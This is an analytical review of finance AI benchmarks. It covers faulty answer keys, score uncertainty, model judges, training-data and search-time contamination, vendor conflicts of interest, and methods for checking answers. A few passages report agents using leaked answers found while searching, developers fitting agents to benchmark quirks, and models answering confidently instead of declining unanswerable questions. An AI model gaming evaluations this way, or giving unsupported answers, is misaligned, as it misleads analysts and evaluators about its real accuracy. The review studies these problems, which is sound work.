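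### Two benchmarks called FrontierFinance

Both FrontierFinance benchmarks appeared in 2026 and go beyond questions with short answers. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) describes the one from Samaya AI, which develops its own AI system for investment research. This benchmark has 220 questions and 11,543 rubric points, or about 52 per question. The questions fall into six categories: screening for investments, company research, financial data and modeling, earnings and events, monitoring, and the analysis of industries and the wider economy.

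SEC filings are the source for 39% of the rubric points overall and 59% of those for financial data questions. For questions about earnings and events, most of the evidence comes from company material such as investor call transcripts. The easiest questions are single lookups, such as how many people US Steel employs. One of the hardest has 300 rubric points and involves screening large biotechnology companies, ranking them by how much analysts disagree about them, and then analyzing the top-ranked company.

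| System | Rubric points met | Cost compared with Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Samaya's own system | 56.0% | About 45% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49.2% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.4% | About 22% |

No system exceeded 33% on screening questions or 39% on questions about industries and the economy. These questions don't name all the relevant companies, so an agent can't be sure when its search is complete.

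Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tools and software around a model strongly affect its score. Samaya's lead is weaker evidence for this because Samaya wrote the test. Its experts produced more than 4,500 questions by the same process and kept about 4,300 for internal development and future releases, so the company's engineers may have had many similar questions to practice on. In *finance ai benchmarks are misleading*, theagenticanalyst audits the benchmark's answer keys and adds that each system was run only once, without error bars.

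The study also found that some agents went straight to web addresses memorized in training instead of searching, a fault similar to Llama inventing documents. Many of those addresses didn't work, and the failed attempts wasted tokens and filled the prompt with useless text.

The unrelated benchmark, *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), comes from Kensho and S&P Global. In its 25 tasks, agents build complete financial models in spreadsheets, for example to value a buyout of the games company Electronic Arts. The agents have to collect the data from filings and other sources themselves. Finance experts graded ten of the tasks.

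| Who built the model | Average score | Average hours | Models to rebuild from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 77.2% | 18.3 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 0.97 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 0.71 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.4 beat the human expert on three of the ten tasks. Krumdick and colleagues found that both agents were good at extracting information from the source documents but could not reliably turn it into a precise spreadsheet that someone else could check, so finding the filings was not their main obstacle.

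Newer agents have similar trouble even when someone gives them the files. *DeepFinance* (Sonwalkar, 2026) tested 22 model set-ups on 21 private equity and investment banking tasks, each with 19 files on average. The best, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, met 57.6% of the rubric points. The leading models often made errors that better search tools would not fix: they calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, or found evidence that should have affected the decision but didn't use it.

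## How far can the published scores be trusted?

Benchmarks sometimes mark a model's answer wrong because the answer key is mistaken. The answer key for FinanceBench's 150 public questions matters most because so many later studies have used it. Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026) used a program to compare the released files with one another and with the filings.

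### Two defects in FinanceBench's files

The release contains the reference answers twice, in the dataset and in the files of the models' responses from 2023. For 51 questions, both versions are numbers that a program can compare, and for 15 of these they differ by a factor of exactly 100. All 15 questions ask for a percentage. For example, the dataset has "1.9%" where the response files have 0.019.

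This problem doesn't affect the 2023 scores, because people marked the responses and accepted harmless changes of unit. But a program that only matches numbers, with the results files as its key, would mark the correct answer, 1.9%, wrong and might accept 0.019%, which is too small by a factor of 100. Fifteen questions are 10% of the public set, so the choice of file alone could lower a good model's score by ten percentage points. Most of the lost points would be in numerical reasoning, since models usually have to calculate percentages. Tesseract Academy also found that four of 16 percentage questions have a reference answer that is a ratio below 1.

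The other defect is that FinanceBench counts pages from 0, so it lists page 60 of a PDF as page 59. This was true of all 187 evidence pages that the audit could locate. An evaluator who counts from 1 will give the model the page before the one with the evidence. In a retrieval test, the same mistake scores the right page as a miss and the page before it as a hit. It affects every question that depends on the filing, but does the least harm to judgements that a model can make from general knowledge.

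The evidence itself was sound. All 189 quoted passages match the text of the pages they come from.

### Audits of three newer keys

The Agentic Analyst, a blog by a former hedge fund analyst, had audited three other finance benchmarks by August 2026. The author competes with the companies that made them.

| Benchmark | Main kind of question | Faulty answers |
|---|---|---|
| FinRetrieval | Extraction | 2.2% of 500 |
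| BigFinanceBench | Numerical reasoning | 12% of the 50 public questions |
| FrontierFinance (Samaya) | Open-ended research | 74% of 220 |

The rates of faulty answer keys rise as the questions demand more judgement, but the keys also get longer. If each of the roughly 52 points in a FrontierFinance key had a 2.6% chance of being faulty, and the faults were independent, 74% of the keys would contain at least one. FrontierFinance may therefore be hardly worse than FinRetrieval per point. The comparison is rough because some faults invalidate a whole key.

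In FinRetrieval, the faults were mostly copying errors, such as transposed digits or a decimal comma read as a decimal point. The 2.2% amounts to 11 answers. The best setup made only 46 errors, so wrong keys could account for up to a quarter of them, though 11 wrong keys would hardly matter for a weak model. Primer's *From 90% to 100%* (2026) disputes three answers in the same benchmark. In one case, the key gives a forecast by Planet Labs as −$39 million, while Primer found −$36 million in the filing. In another, the key is in pounds, but Ferguson reports the item in dollars.

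The BigFinanceBench faults were errors of analysis. Some reference answers contradicted their own inputs, and in one the calculated payment to a fund's managers exceeded the fund's earnings. A second expert had recalculated every answer without catching these faults. Rogo kept only questions that leading systems had failed, which may have made such faults more common, because a competent model will fail a question whose reference answer is wrong. Because the sample was only 50 answers, the six faulty ones are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 24%.

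In FrontierFinance, 163 answer keys have a fault, and the author judged 75 of them bad enough to cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Some of the faults are plain errors. One question asks for the brewer Molson Coors' volume by brand and region, but 52 of the 53 essential data points in the key concern net sales. Another question, dated October 2025, asks for Simon Property Group's debt as of the latest quarter, but the key uses figures from March of that year.

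Other faults occur where the answer key treats a choice as a fact. A question about Norwegian Cruise Line has 199 points, and 191 of them reproduce one analyst's debt model, including its assumptions. An analyst who built a different but reasonable model would fail nearly all of them. A question about the "top 10" quantum computing companies doesn't define "top", yet the key requires one particular list, which leaves out IonQ. All 17 keys for screening questions had a fault, compared with 44% of those for earnings and events.

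### A blind check of the audit

Because a competitor might find faults too readily, the author had two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, re-examine 73 of the flagged keys, mixed with 20 that had seemed sound and with all labels removed. For each key, one agent argued that it was defective, another defended it, and a third checked the quotations and decided.

| Finding | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Both |
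|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged keys with a problem (of 73) | 67 | 73 | 67 |
| Flagged keys that would fail a correct answer (of 73) | 54 | 29 | 26 |

Both models also found a problem in five of the 20 keys that had seemed sound. Their results therefore confirm that the flagged keys are worse than the others, although the models may find faults rather easily. The results don't confirm how serious the faults are. A third model, used to arbitrate, judged the faults in 39 of 72 keys serious enough to cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. When the author repeated 20 cases, Claude reached the same decision in 19 and GPT in only 11. A cautious reading is that at least 26 keys, or 12% of the benchmark, could cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, well below the author's figure of 75. The check also left out most of the keys with milder faults.

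No reply from Samaya, Rogo or Daloopa seems to be public. Zhang and colleagues already concede part of the criticism in their paper, acknowledging that two analysts can give different but equally valid answers to a screening question and that the answer closer to the key will score higher. They argue that this averages out over many questions. Averaging removes luck, but not a recurring advantage such as a system's habit of organising answers the way the key's writers do.

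The author also points out that all eleven published systems score lower in the categories with more faulty keys. This is weak evidence that the faults cause the low scores, because there are only six categories and open-ended questions are probably harder both to answer and to write keys for.

### How much a score can vary by chance

Even if the answer key is perfect, a score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. GPT-4-Turbo answered 118 of 150 questions correctly, or 79%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 84%. Another 150 similar questions could easily have given a score several points higher or lower.

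For a group of *n* questions with a share *p* answered correctly, the margin is approximately:

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

A score near 79% on 50 questions has a margin of error of 11 points either way, and a score near 50% has a margin of 14 points. In a comparison of two groups of 50 questions, both scores have this error, so scores near 79% have to differ by about 16 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

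Comparisons between models are more precise than comparisons between kinds of question, because two models can answer the same questions, and only those that one got right and the other got wrong affect the difference in their scores. But GPT-4-Turbo's lead over Claude2 with the whole filing, 118 correct answers to 114, is still too small to show that it is the better model. Even if GPT-4-Turbo got every question right that Claude2 did, the two would differ on only four questions, and if they were equally good, there would be a one in eight chance of all four favoring the same model.

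No question tests both extraction and logical reasoning, so the two cannot be compared question by question. A test would need nearly 500 questions of each kind to establish a five-point difference between them at scores around 80%. FinanceBench's public set has about a dozen questions that ask for a judgement. LangChain ReAct scored 60% on the ten judgement questions in the DANA test, which is compatible with a true rate from 31% to 83%.

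Some differences are too large to be due to chance. On Finance Agent v2, the best scores for earnings analysis and financial modeling are 50 points apart. Fin-RATE has 2,500 questions per task, which is enough to establish that the models it tested did worse on comparisons between companies than on questions about single passages.

A model can also give different answers to the same question. Wang and colleagues ran each BigFinanceBench question three times and found that the rubric score on a typical question had a standard deviation of 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 10.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But over the whole benchmark, this variation adds less than a quarter of a point to the uncertainty of any model's score.

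FrontierFinance has far fewer questions and only one run per system. If its systems varied as much as Gemini did, two equally good ones could finish about two points apart by chance. The Agentic Analyst criticises Samaya for claiming first place with a lead of 1.6 points. That lead is consistent with the 50.8% score Samaya announced for its system, but in the paper the system leads Claude Fable 5 by nearly seven points. Variation between runs is unlikely to explain a lead that large, but the size of the lead doesn't show how good the answer key is.

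### How well model judges mark

Most of the recent scores come from language models acting as judges of the answers. Fin-RATE, by Jiang and colleagues, has the best check of such judges on finance questions. It compared three of them with human markers on 4,500 questions, and the table shows how often each judge agreed with the humans.

| Judge | One passage | Across years | Across companies |
|---|---|---|---|
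| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84% | 81% | 83% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84% | 85% | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| All three, weighted | 89% | 90% | 90% |

The last row slightly overstates agreement, because Jiang and colleagues chose the weights that gave the best agreement on these same questions. For questions across years and companies, GPT-5's marks count for 74% of the total. GPT-5 is also the top model on both tasks, and the published agreement rates don't show whether it marks its own answers more leniently. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the most weight as a judge on single-passage questions but scores only 20% on them, so a judge doesn't necessarily favor its own answers.

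These tasks differ in how many filings they involve, so the table can't separate numbers from judgements. *FinLFQA* (2025) comes closer, comparing GPT-4o's marks on 50 long answers with those of two people with finance backgrounds. The correlation was 0.81 for whether the numbers were correct and 0.63 for whether the filing supported the answer's claims. The gap is uncertain with only 50 answers, though it is in the expected direction, since a judge can check a number against the answer key but has to read the evidence to check a claim.

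Agreement also varies by task. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), a Chinese finance benchmark, had three professionals review a tenth of the judged answers in each of 21 tasks. It reports agreement from 0.64 to 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures are averages over pairs of experts, so they may partly measure how much the experts agreed with one another.

BigFinanceBench shows the same contrast between results and reasoning. Its two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, almost always agreed on whether a final answer was correct (0.95 or higher on the same scale). On the rubric points for intermediate steps, Claude's score for GPT-5.5 was 5.3 points higher than Gemini's. GPT-5.5 would rank first if Claude were the only judge and third if Gemini were. Both judges use the same answer key, so their agreement on final answers would not reveal an error in the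 key.

Errors by model judges therefore distort scores for logical reasoning most. For extraction, rigid marking is a bigger problem. In its 2025 test of single figures, Daloopa traced about half of the errors to the handling of ambiguous questions and another quarter to rounding or formatting. Looser marking still requires someone to set a pass threshold. Sporer asks models for a company's key financial figures and passes an answer if it includes 60% of the figures in the answer key and all the headline ones. A stricter threshold would lower every model's score.

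### Questions the models may have seen

FinanceBench's public questions and answers have been online since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them. The models may also have been trained on the filings. Panda assumes this is true of the models tested on FinVerBench, and concedes that the test can't separate memory from reasoning unless it uses invented companies or filings newer than the models.

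The evidence on how much models remember is mixed. *Profit Mirage* (2025) asked models about share prices and market events from January 2022 to June 2023. Average accuracy ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on how shares reacted to events. *MacroLens* (2026) asked for closing prices on 200 combinations of company and date up to June 2025. GPT-5.1 declined every time. Gemini 3 Flash answered most often, but came within 5% of the true price in 8.5% of cases. Older prices have had longer to spread across the web, which could explain much of the difference.

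Evidence about share prices may not apply to filings, however. *EDINET-Bench* (2025) gave models figures from Japanese companies' financial statements and asked them to name the company. No model succeeded more than 5% of the time. This is reassuring, but naming a company from a page of figures is harder than recalling a figure from "3M, capital expenditure, 2018", and it is the easier kind of recall that would raise a score.

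Memorization probably inflates extraction scores most, because a model can answer the question by remembering a single number. Calculation questions are less vulnerable if their results have never been published, but the ratios in FinanceBench's answer key have been. To reduce the risk of memorization, Sporer kept the Financial Touchstone questions off the web until their release, although the annual reports they draw on were already public.

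An agent with web access can also come across the answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with medical questions. On one older benchmark, the agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. After finding a leaked answer, it was right more than 95% of the time and often dropped its earlier reasoning. The overall effect was at most 4% on any benchmark.

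Finance questions are probably less exposed, because exam websites don't copy them. The risk depends on what the makers publish. Rogo has released 50 of its 928 questions, but Samaya has released all 220 FrontierFinance questions with their answer keys, so FrontierFinance scores for agents tested from now on deserve more suspicion. The agent in *AgenticRAG* searched a closed collection of filings, so it could not have found FinanceBench's answers this way.

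Developers can also fit an agent's software to a benchmark without any answers leaking. Zhu and colleagues give an example from OfficeQA, whose questions are about US Treasury Bulletins. In those documents, 95% of unit statements are on the line directly before a table. A rule to look there for the unit would therefore raise the score. It would work equally well on held-out questions, because they use the same documents, but it could fail on a filing that states its units elsewhere. Such rules inflate scores for extraction and numerical reasoning, where a wrong unit makes the answer wrong.

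### Knowing what happened next

Live web access causes a different problem when a question has a past date, because the agent can find out what happened afterward. One FrontierFinance question, from September 2024, asks what each possible result of that year's US election would mean for markets. An agent that searches in 2026 can read who won and how markets reacted. Another question asks which risks could stop the retailer Target from meeting its goals, and the agent can look up what went wrong.

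According to The Agentic Analyst, the published software makes this worse by telling every model to answer as if it were March 1, 2026. Zhang and colleagues say instead that they told each system to work from the question's date. They also left out questions that ask for predictions. The published software may differ from what they ran. Either way, the open-source agent could still read pages published after the question's date. Only Samaya's own system had a cut-off date, and it applied only to data that Samaya indexes itself.

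The cut-off could even help Samaya's system. The answer keys are based on the facts as of the question's date, so hiding later filings makes it easier to pick the right "latest quarter".

Hindsight most distorts judgements about risks and prospects. It hardly affects the extraction of historical figures, though if a company has restated its accounts, the agent could find a number in a later filing that doesn't match the answer key.

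### Companies that test their own products

Many of the newer finance benchmarks come from companies that sell to financial analysts. Samaya's system came first on Samaya's own benchmark, and the top scores on FinRetrieval give analysts a reason to buy Daloopa's database. However, Kim and Huang publish their questions, answers and complete records of the agents' tool calls, so outsiders could find the errors. Daloopa's *The promise and the gap* also says the differences between its three best setups are within the margin of error.

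Primer reported 289 correct answers out of 289 on FinRetrieval, but it tested only the questions about British, American and European companies whose documents it had already processed. It then reviewed the disputed answers itself and decided some of them in its own favor. A few of those decisions may well be right, given the faults in the answer key. But Primer describes reviewing only cases where its agent and the key disagreed, so the review would have missed any case where both gave the same wrong answer.

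Academic work can have the same weakness. Sporer had several models answer the questions, reviewed every response that the judge had marked wrong, and corrected 67 incomplete and 15 unsupported reference answers. These corrections surely improved the answer key, but because the review covered only responses marked wrong, it could only move the key closer to the models' answers. The main judge was Claude Opus 4.6, which also ranked first, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 second. Sporer does not report how a judge from another company would have ranked them.

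Conflicts of interest do the most damage when the answer key depends partly on opinion. Anyone can check a disputed capital expenditure figure against the filing in a minute. But if a company writes both the questions and the list of points a good answer must contain, an outsider has to redo the analysis to judge whether the list is fair.

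## Can a user catch a wrong answer without redoing the work?

An analyst at work has no answer key, so a wrong figure looks just like a right one. When a model refuses to answer, the analyst loses only the time it takes to look the figure up, but other figures may come to depend on a wrong answer before anyone notices.

### What a wrong answer costs

When Islam and colleagues had models search one store for all filings, Llama2 and GPT-4-Turbo got the same number of questions right, but Llama2 mostly gave wrong answers where GPT-4-Turbo mostly refused. If a wrong answer costs *w* and a refusal costs *r*, their failures on the 150 questions cost:

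Llama2: 104*w* + 17*r*

GPT-4-Turbo: 20*w* + 101*r*

Llama2 loses 84 × (*w* − *r*) more time than GPT-4-Turbo, where *w* is the time lost to a wrong answer and *r* the time lost to a refusal, so it is the worse choice whenever a wrong answer loses more time than a refusal. Suppose that looking up a figure takes four minutes and repairing the damage from a wrong one takes 40. An analyst then spends an average of about 28 minutes per question with Llama2 and about eight with GPT-4-Turbo, compared with four minutes without a model. If a lookup takes four minutes, GPT-4-Turbo saves time only if a wrong answer takes less than about ten minutes to repair, and Llama2 only if it takes less than about five.

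### A check that needs no answer key

Automatic checks could stop some wrong answers from reaching the analyst. Tesseract Academy tried several on the 2,400 FinanceBench responses that people had graded in 2023. Its program doesn't call a model or use the reference answer. It covered the 1,617 responses that attempted a numerical answer, 31.2% of which were wrong.

| Reason for holding a response back | Responses held back | Wrong answers caught | Share of held-back responses that were wrong | Accuracy of the rest |
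|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | – | – | 68.8% |
| Figure is not on the evidence page | 39.5% | 57.4% | 45.5% | 78.0% |
| Figure is nowhere in the filing | 4.1% | 3.6% | 27.3% | 68.6% |
| Figure is not on the page and can't be derived by arithmetic | 0.6% | 0.4% | 22.2% | 68.7% |
| Arithmetic in the response is wrong | 1.4% | 4.0% | 90.9% | 69.6% |

Checking whether the answer's figure appears on the evidence page worked far better than searching the whole filing for it. The median filing contains 1,270 distinct numbers, compared with 69 on the evidence page, so a wrong figure is much more likely to match something in the filing by coincidence. A citation that names only the filing is therefore almost no help in catching a wrong answer.

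The page check raised accuracy from 68.8% to 78.0%, but it held back about 40% of the responses. Based on the table's percentages, these included about 290 wrong answers and 350 correct ones. Many of the correct ones were probably calculated figures, which don't appear on any page. Of the 51 reference answers that are plain numbers, 32 don't appear in the quoted evidence.

Tesseract Academy tried to fix this by excusing any figure that simple arithmetic could produce from the numbers cited. This made the check useless, because it excused 629 of the 638 held-back responses, and those were wrong more often than the nine that remained. The rule excuses a wrong ratio if the arithmetic is right, even when the inputs are wrong. For example, if a model divides 3M's 2017 capital expenditure by its 2018 sales, the resulting 4.2% would pass because the division is correct, even though the years don't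 match.

The 57.4% also depends on FinanceBench's annotators having already identified the evidence page. For an analyst, the program would have to rely on the page that the model cites or the search returns. If that is the wrong page, a figure copied from it will still pass the check. Tesseract Academy recommends checking against the retrieved passage but doesn't report results for that.

As models improve, a larger share of the answers this check holds back are correct. In a setup where 78% of all answers were wrong, 93% of the held-back answers were wrong. In a setup where 11% of all answers were wrong, that share fell to 21%. With current models, most held-back answers would probably be correct.

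Using a model to check answers has given mixed results. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) describes a system that checks its own answers to FinQA questions. It caught 58.4% of the wrong ones, about the same share as the page check, and 76.2% of the answers it rejected were wrong. But in *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 600 answers about totals in financial statements and rejected 247 of the roughly 500 correct ones.

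### What should come with each kind of answer

The evidence that would help a user check an answer depends on the kind of question. The table lists that evidence for each of the three questions about 3M's 2018 filing.

| Kind of question | Answer | What should come with it | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | $1,577 million | Filing, page, row, column heading and unit | Whether the cell matches the question |
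| Numerical reasoning | 4.8% of revenue | The formula, and the same details for each input | The cells, the arithmetic and the choice of formula |
| Logical reasoning | Not capital-intensive | The ratios, the standard applied and any evidence against the verdict | The ratios, and whether the standard is reasonable |

The most useful citation for an extracted figure points to a single cell. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a four-week pilot in which 24 analysts used a checking system on 43 filings. The analysts strongly preferred references to a table, row and column over references to a paragraph, and reported that they could check an answer in seconds instead of minutes. Nobody timed them, and the pilot had no control group. The citation also needs to include the column heading and unit, because a quotation that does appear in the filing can still give a figure for the wrong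 year or at the wrong scale, as Nandula found with the quotation checker.

A calculated answer needs the same details for every input. *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (2026) makes a similar point: the user has to check each cited cell's period, measure and accounting role as well as the sum. Repeating the sum alone would catch very little. Guan and colleagues sorted 190 wrong answers by financial agents according to the earliest cause of the error:

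| Cause of the error | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported source | 145 (76.3%) |
| Wrong definition, method or interpretation | 32 (16.8%) |
| Figures that are not comparable | 8 (4.2%) |
| Wrong or outdated period | 3 (1.6%) |
| Arithmetic, sign or accounting identity | 2 (1.1%) |

A model assigned these categories and no person checked them, so the shares are approximate. One agent read the wrong Walmart table and reported that income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. Another agent calculated the Resource Industries segment's share of Caterpillar's revenue. It divided by total company revenue and got 19.1%, but the expected answer was 17.5%, which comes from dividing by the combined revenue of the reportable segments. The agent had found both totals, and a user who saw only the division would have had no reason to object.

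Some systems restrict which numbers a model may write. *FinVeriQA* rejects a draft report that contains a figure its own code didn't calculate or cites a passage the model didn't receive. After a second failed draft, it fills in a template. These checks stop invented figures but can't detect when the code used the wrong inputs.

Recalculation works much better when something other than the answer determines the formula. In the system that Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, built, a program takes the inputs from XBRL data. It takes the formula from the question, the company's XBRL calculation rules, a list of standard definitions or the text of the filing. For Apple's operating expenses in fiscal 2025, it adds research and development to selling, general and administrative costs (in millions of dollars):

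34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151

The program accepts only answers that match this total within rounding. If it can't establish the inputs or the formula, it makes no decision. On 600 questions about such totals, it accepted 304 correct answers from Qwen3-30B and no wrong ones. A model judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones. The program's calculation doesn't depend on the answer being checked, whereas the exception in Tesseract Academy's test allowed any calculation that led to the answer.

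These questions suit the method because the company's own data usually defines the sum. More complex answers are harder to verify. Guan and colleagues applied similar checks, with added rules for periods, units and definitions, to 357 multi-step answers by agents. Their system accepted 21 of the 190 wrong answers, while a model judge with less evidence accepted 120. But the system accepted only 69 of the 167 correct answers, rejected 65 and left 33 undecided. They designed the rules after studying the wrong answers in this set, so the system may do worse on new answers.

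A user can't check a judgement by comparing it with a single figure in the filing or by redoing a calculation. Tesseract Academy concedes that its check is much less informative for such answers. The user can still check the facts on which the judgement is based. In one of Guan and colleagues' examples, an agent found that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations fell due after more than five years, called this the majority and concluded that there was little short-term pressure on the company's cash. A user who sees the percentage can tell that it is less than half.

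Stating the standard helps in the same way. An analyst who reads that 3M's liquidity is unhealthy because its quick ratio is 0.96 and the threshold is 1 can dispute either the ratio or the threshold. Users have more trouble supplying evidence against the verdict, because they can't tell what a one-sided answer has left out. *EvidenceLens* (2026) presents a prototype that shows supporting and contradicting evidence for each claim. The paper proposes a timed comparison with ordinary citations, which had not yet been run.

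### Is checking quicker than doing the work?

Mateega and colleagues argue in the FinanceQA paper that a model with 80% accuracy has very little practical value. Analysts can't know which fifth of the answers is wrong, so they have to check them all. They must check that each number is correct and belongs in the calculation, and that no numbers are missing. According to the paper, this often takes longer than doing the analysis from scratch. A model becomes much more useful once it is accurate enough for professionals to trust.

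The reply is that checking a cited answer may be much quicker than producing one. Suppose a question takes *r* minutes by hand and an answer takes *c* minutes to check. A model answers every question, a share *p* correctly. If the analyst checks every answer and redoes the wrong ones, the average time is:

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Checking a model's answers and redoing the wrong ones takes less time on average than doing all the work by hand if *c* is less than *p* × *r*, where *c* is the time to check an answer, *p* is the model's accuracy and *r* is the time to do the work by hand. A model with 80% accuracy therefore saves time if a check takes less than 80% as long as the work itself. Questions in the Finance Agent benchmark took experts about 17 minutes each, so a check would have to take less than about 13 minutes. The formula assumes that the check catches every error.

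Mateega and colleagues give no timings, but their argument is strong for questions like theirs. To check an adjusted EBITDA figure, an analyst has to search the notes for adjustments the model missed, which is most of the original work. The model's citations can't point to adjustments it left out. By contrast, to check 3M's capital expenditure, the analyst only has to look at one cell.

The closest timed evidence comes from *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation* (Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2025), in which three analysts answered questions about nine European banks. The study compared their answers with those of an earlier team that had worked more slowly and reviewed its results. The study's AI tool combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with retrieval from the banks' public reports.

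| How the analysts worked | Minutes per question | All questions | Yes or no | Choice of category | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4.0 | 52.9% | 62.5% | 29.2% | 65.9% |
| Accepted the tool's first answer | About 0.6 | 58.9% | 76.6% | 35.9% | 67.5% |
| Could ask again or open the reports | 1.2 | 65.9% | 84.4% | 40.9% | 76.7% |

The paper gives 0.3 minutes for the second row, but this can't be right because the researchers recorded every time under a minute as 0.5. The three analysts each averaged between 0.5 and 0.7 minutes.

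When the analysts could choose whether to check the tool's answers, they took less than a third of the time they needed by hand and got more answers right. That supports the reply, but they opened the reports for only 24% of the easy questions and just under 40% of the others, and a third of their final answers were still wrong. They had also seen the questions at least two weeks earlier, when they had to accept the tool's first answer. The category questions, which often required a subjective judgement, were the hardest in every condition.

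The analyst who knew the subject best gained the least from the tool. This analyst took 1.9 minutes per question by hand and answered 72.9% correctly. With the tool and optional checks, the time fell to 1.2 minutes per question, but accuracy also fell, to 66.7%. One person's results can't establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that every expert benefits.

A larger study suggests that the form of the evidence matters, although it used popular science articles and members of the public. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge AI answers, about 30% of which were wrong. Each person saw either the full article, three relevant passages or an explanation written by a model.

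| Evidence shown | Seconds per correct judgement | Judgements correct | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the share of wrong answers people accepted varied widely. The averages imply that they accepted about 60% when they read an explanation, compared with 26% when they had the article and 19% when they had passages. Explanations were most harmful when the answer was a list or summary. Judgements about a company also combine several pieces of evidence, so showing users the relevant passages is probably safer than showing them another model's argument that the answer is right. Professional analysts may be harder to persuade than the people in this study.

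### When the filing does not contain the answer

Refusals help only if the model refuses questions it lacks the information to answer. *Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 24 models with FailSafeQA, 220 examples based on shortened 10-Ks. In some tests, the models received the wrong filing or none, and a good response had to decline to answer. In others, they had the right filing and had to answer even though the question had spelling mistakes, missing words or lay wording, or the text had scanning errors. The second column below is the share of examples in which the model gave an acceptable answer to every version.

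| Model | Answered every version | Declined: wrong filing | Declined: no filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 90% | 67% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 52% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85% | 89% | 68% |
| Palmyra-Fin-128k | 83% | 95% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 51% | 22% |

OpenAI's o3-mini was the best at answering but failed to decline in 41% of the cases where it should have. Failure rates for the reasoning models ranged from 41% to 70%. Requests to write something, such as a blog post, were especially risky. When it should have declined, o3-mini did so properly for 63% of questions but only 27% of writing requests.

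Palmyra-Fin had the best balance, but it belongs to Writer, the company that made the test. The judge was a Qwen model, which may have biased the scores towards the other Qwen models. All the models are from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

Instructions may account for part of the problem. The small models in Nandula's test usually recognised when a figure was missing, but their answer format included a "not found" option, and they had only three pages to search.

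Later work suggests that better reasoning doesn't always make models better at declining unanswerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often show internal signs of recognising that a question has no answer, yet still fail to decline it. *RealFin* (2026) tests models on finance questions that leave out a necessary condition. Reasoning models were better at detecting the omission but sometimes inferred more than the question supported. Finance-trained models guessed less but had trouble identifying what was missing.

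*RealFin* also sets a higher standard for refusals, requiring them to identify the missing information and request it. A reply such as "The balance sheet is here, but I need the cash flow statement" saves an analyst more time than "I cannot answer".

Software can detect a failed upload before the model sees the question. Kamble and colleagues think it can't detect an irrelevant document that early, but company filings are easier to check than most documents. A program could compare the company and fiscal year in the question with those on the filing's cover page, and stop if they don't match.
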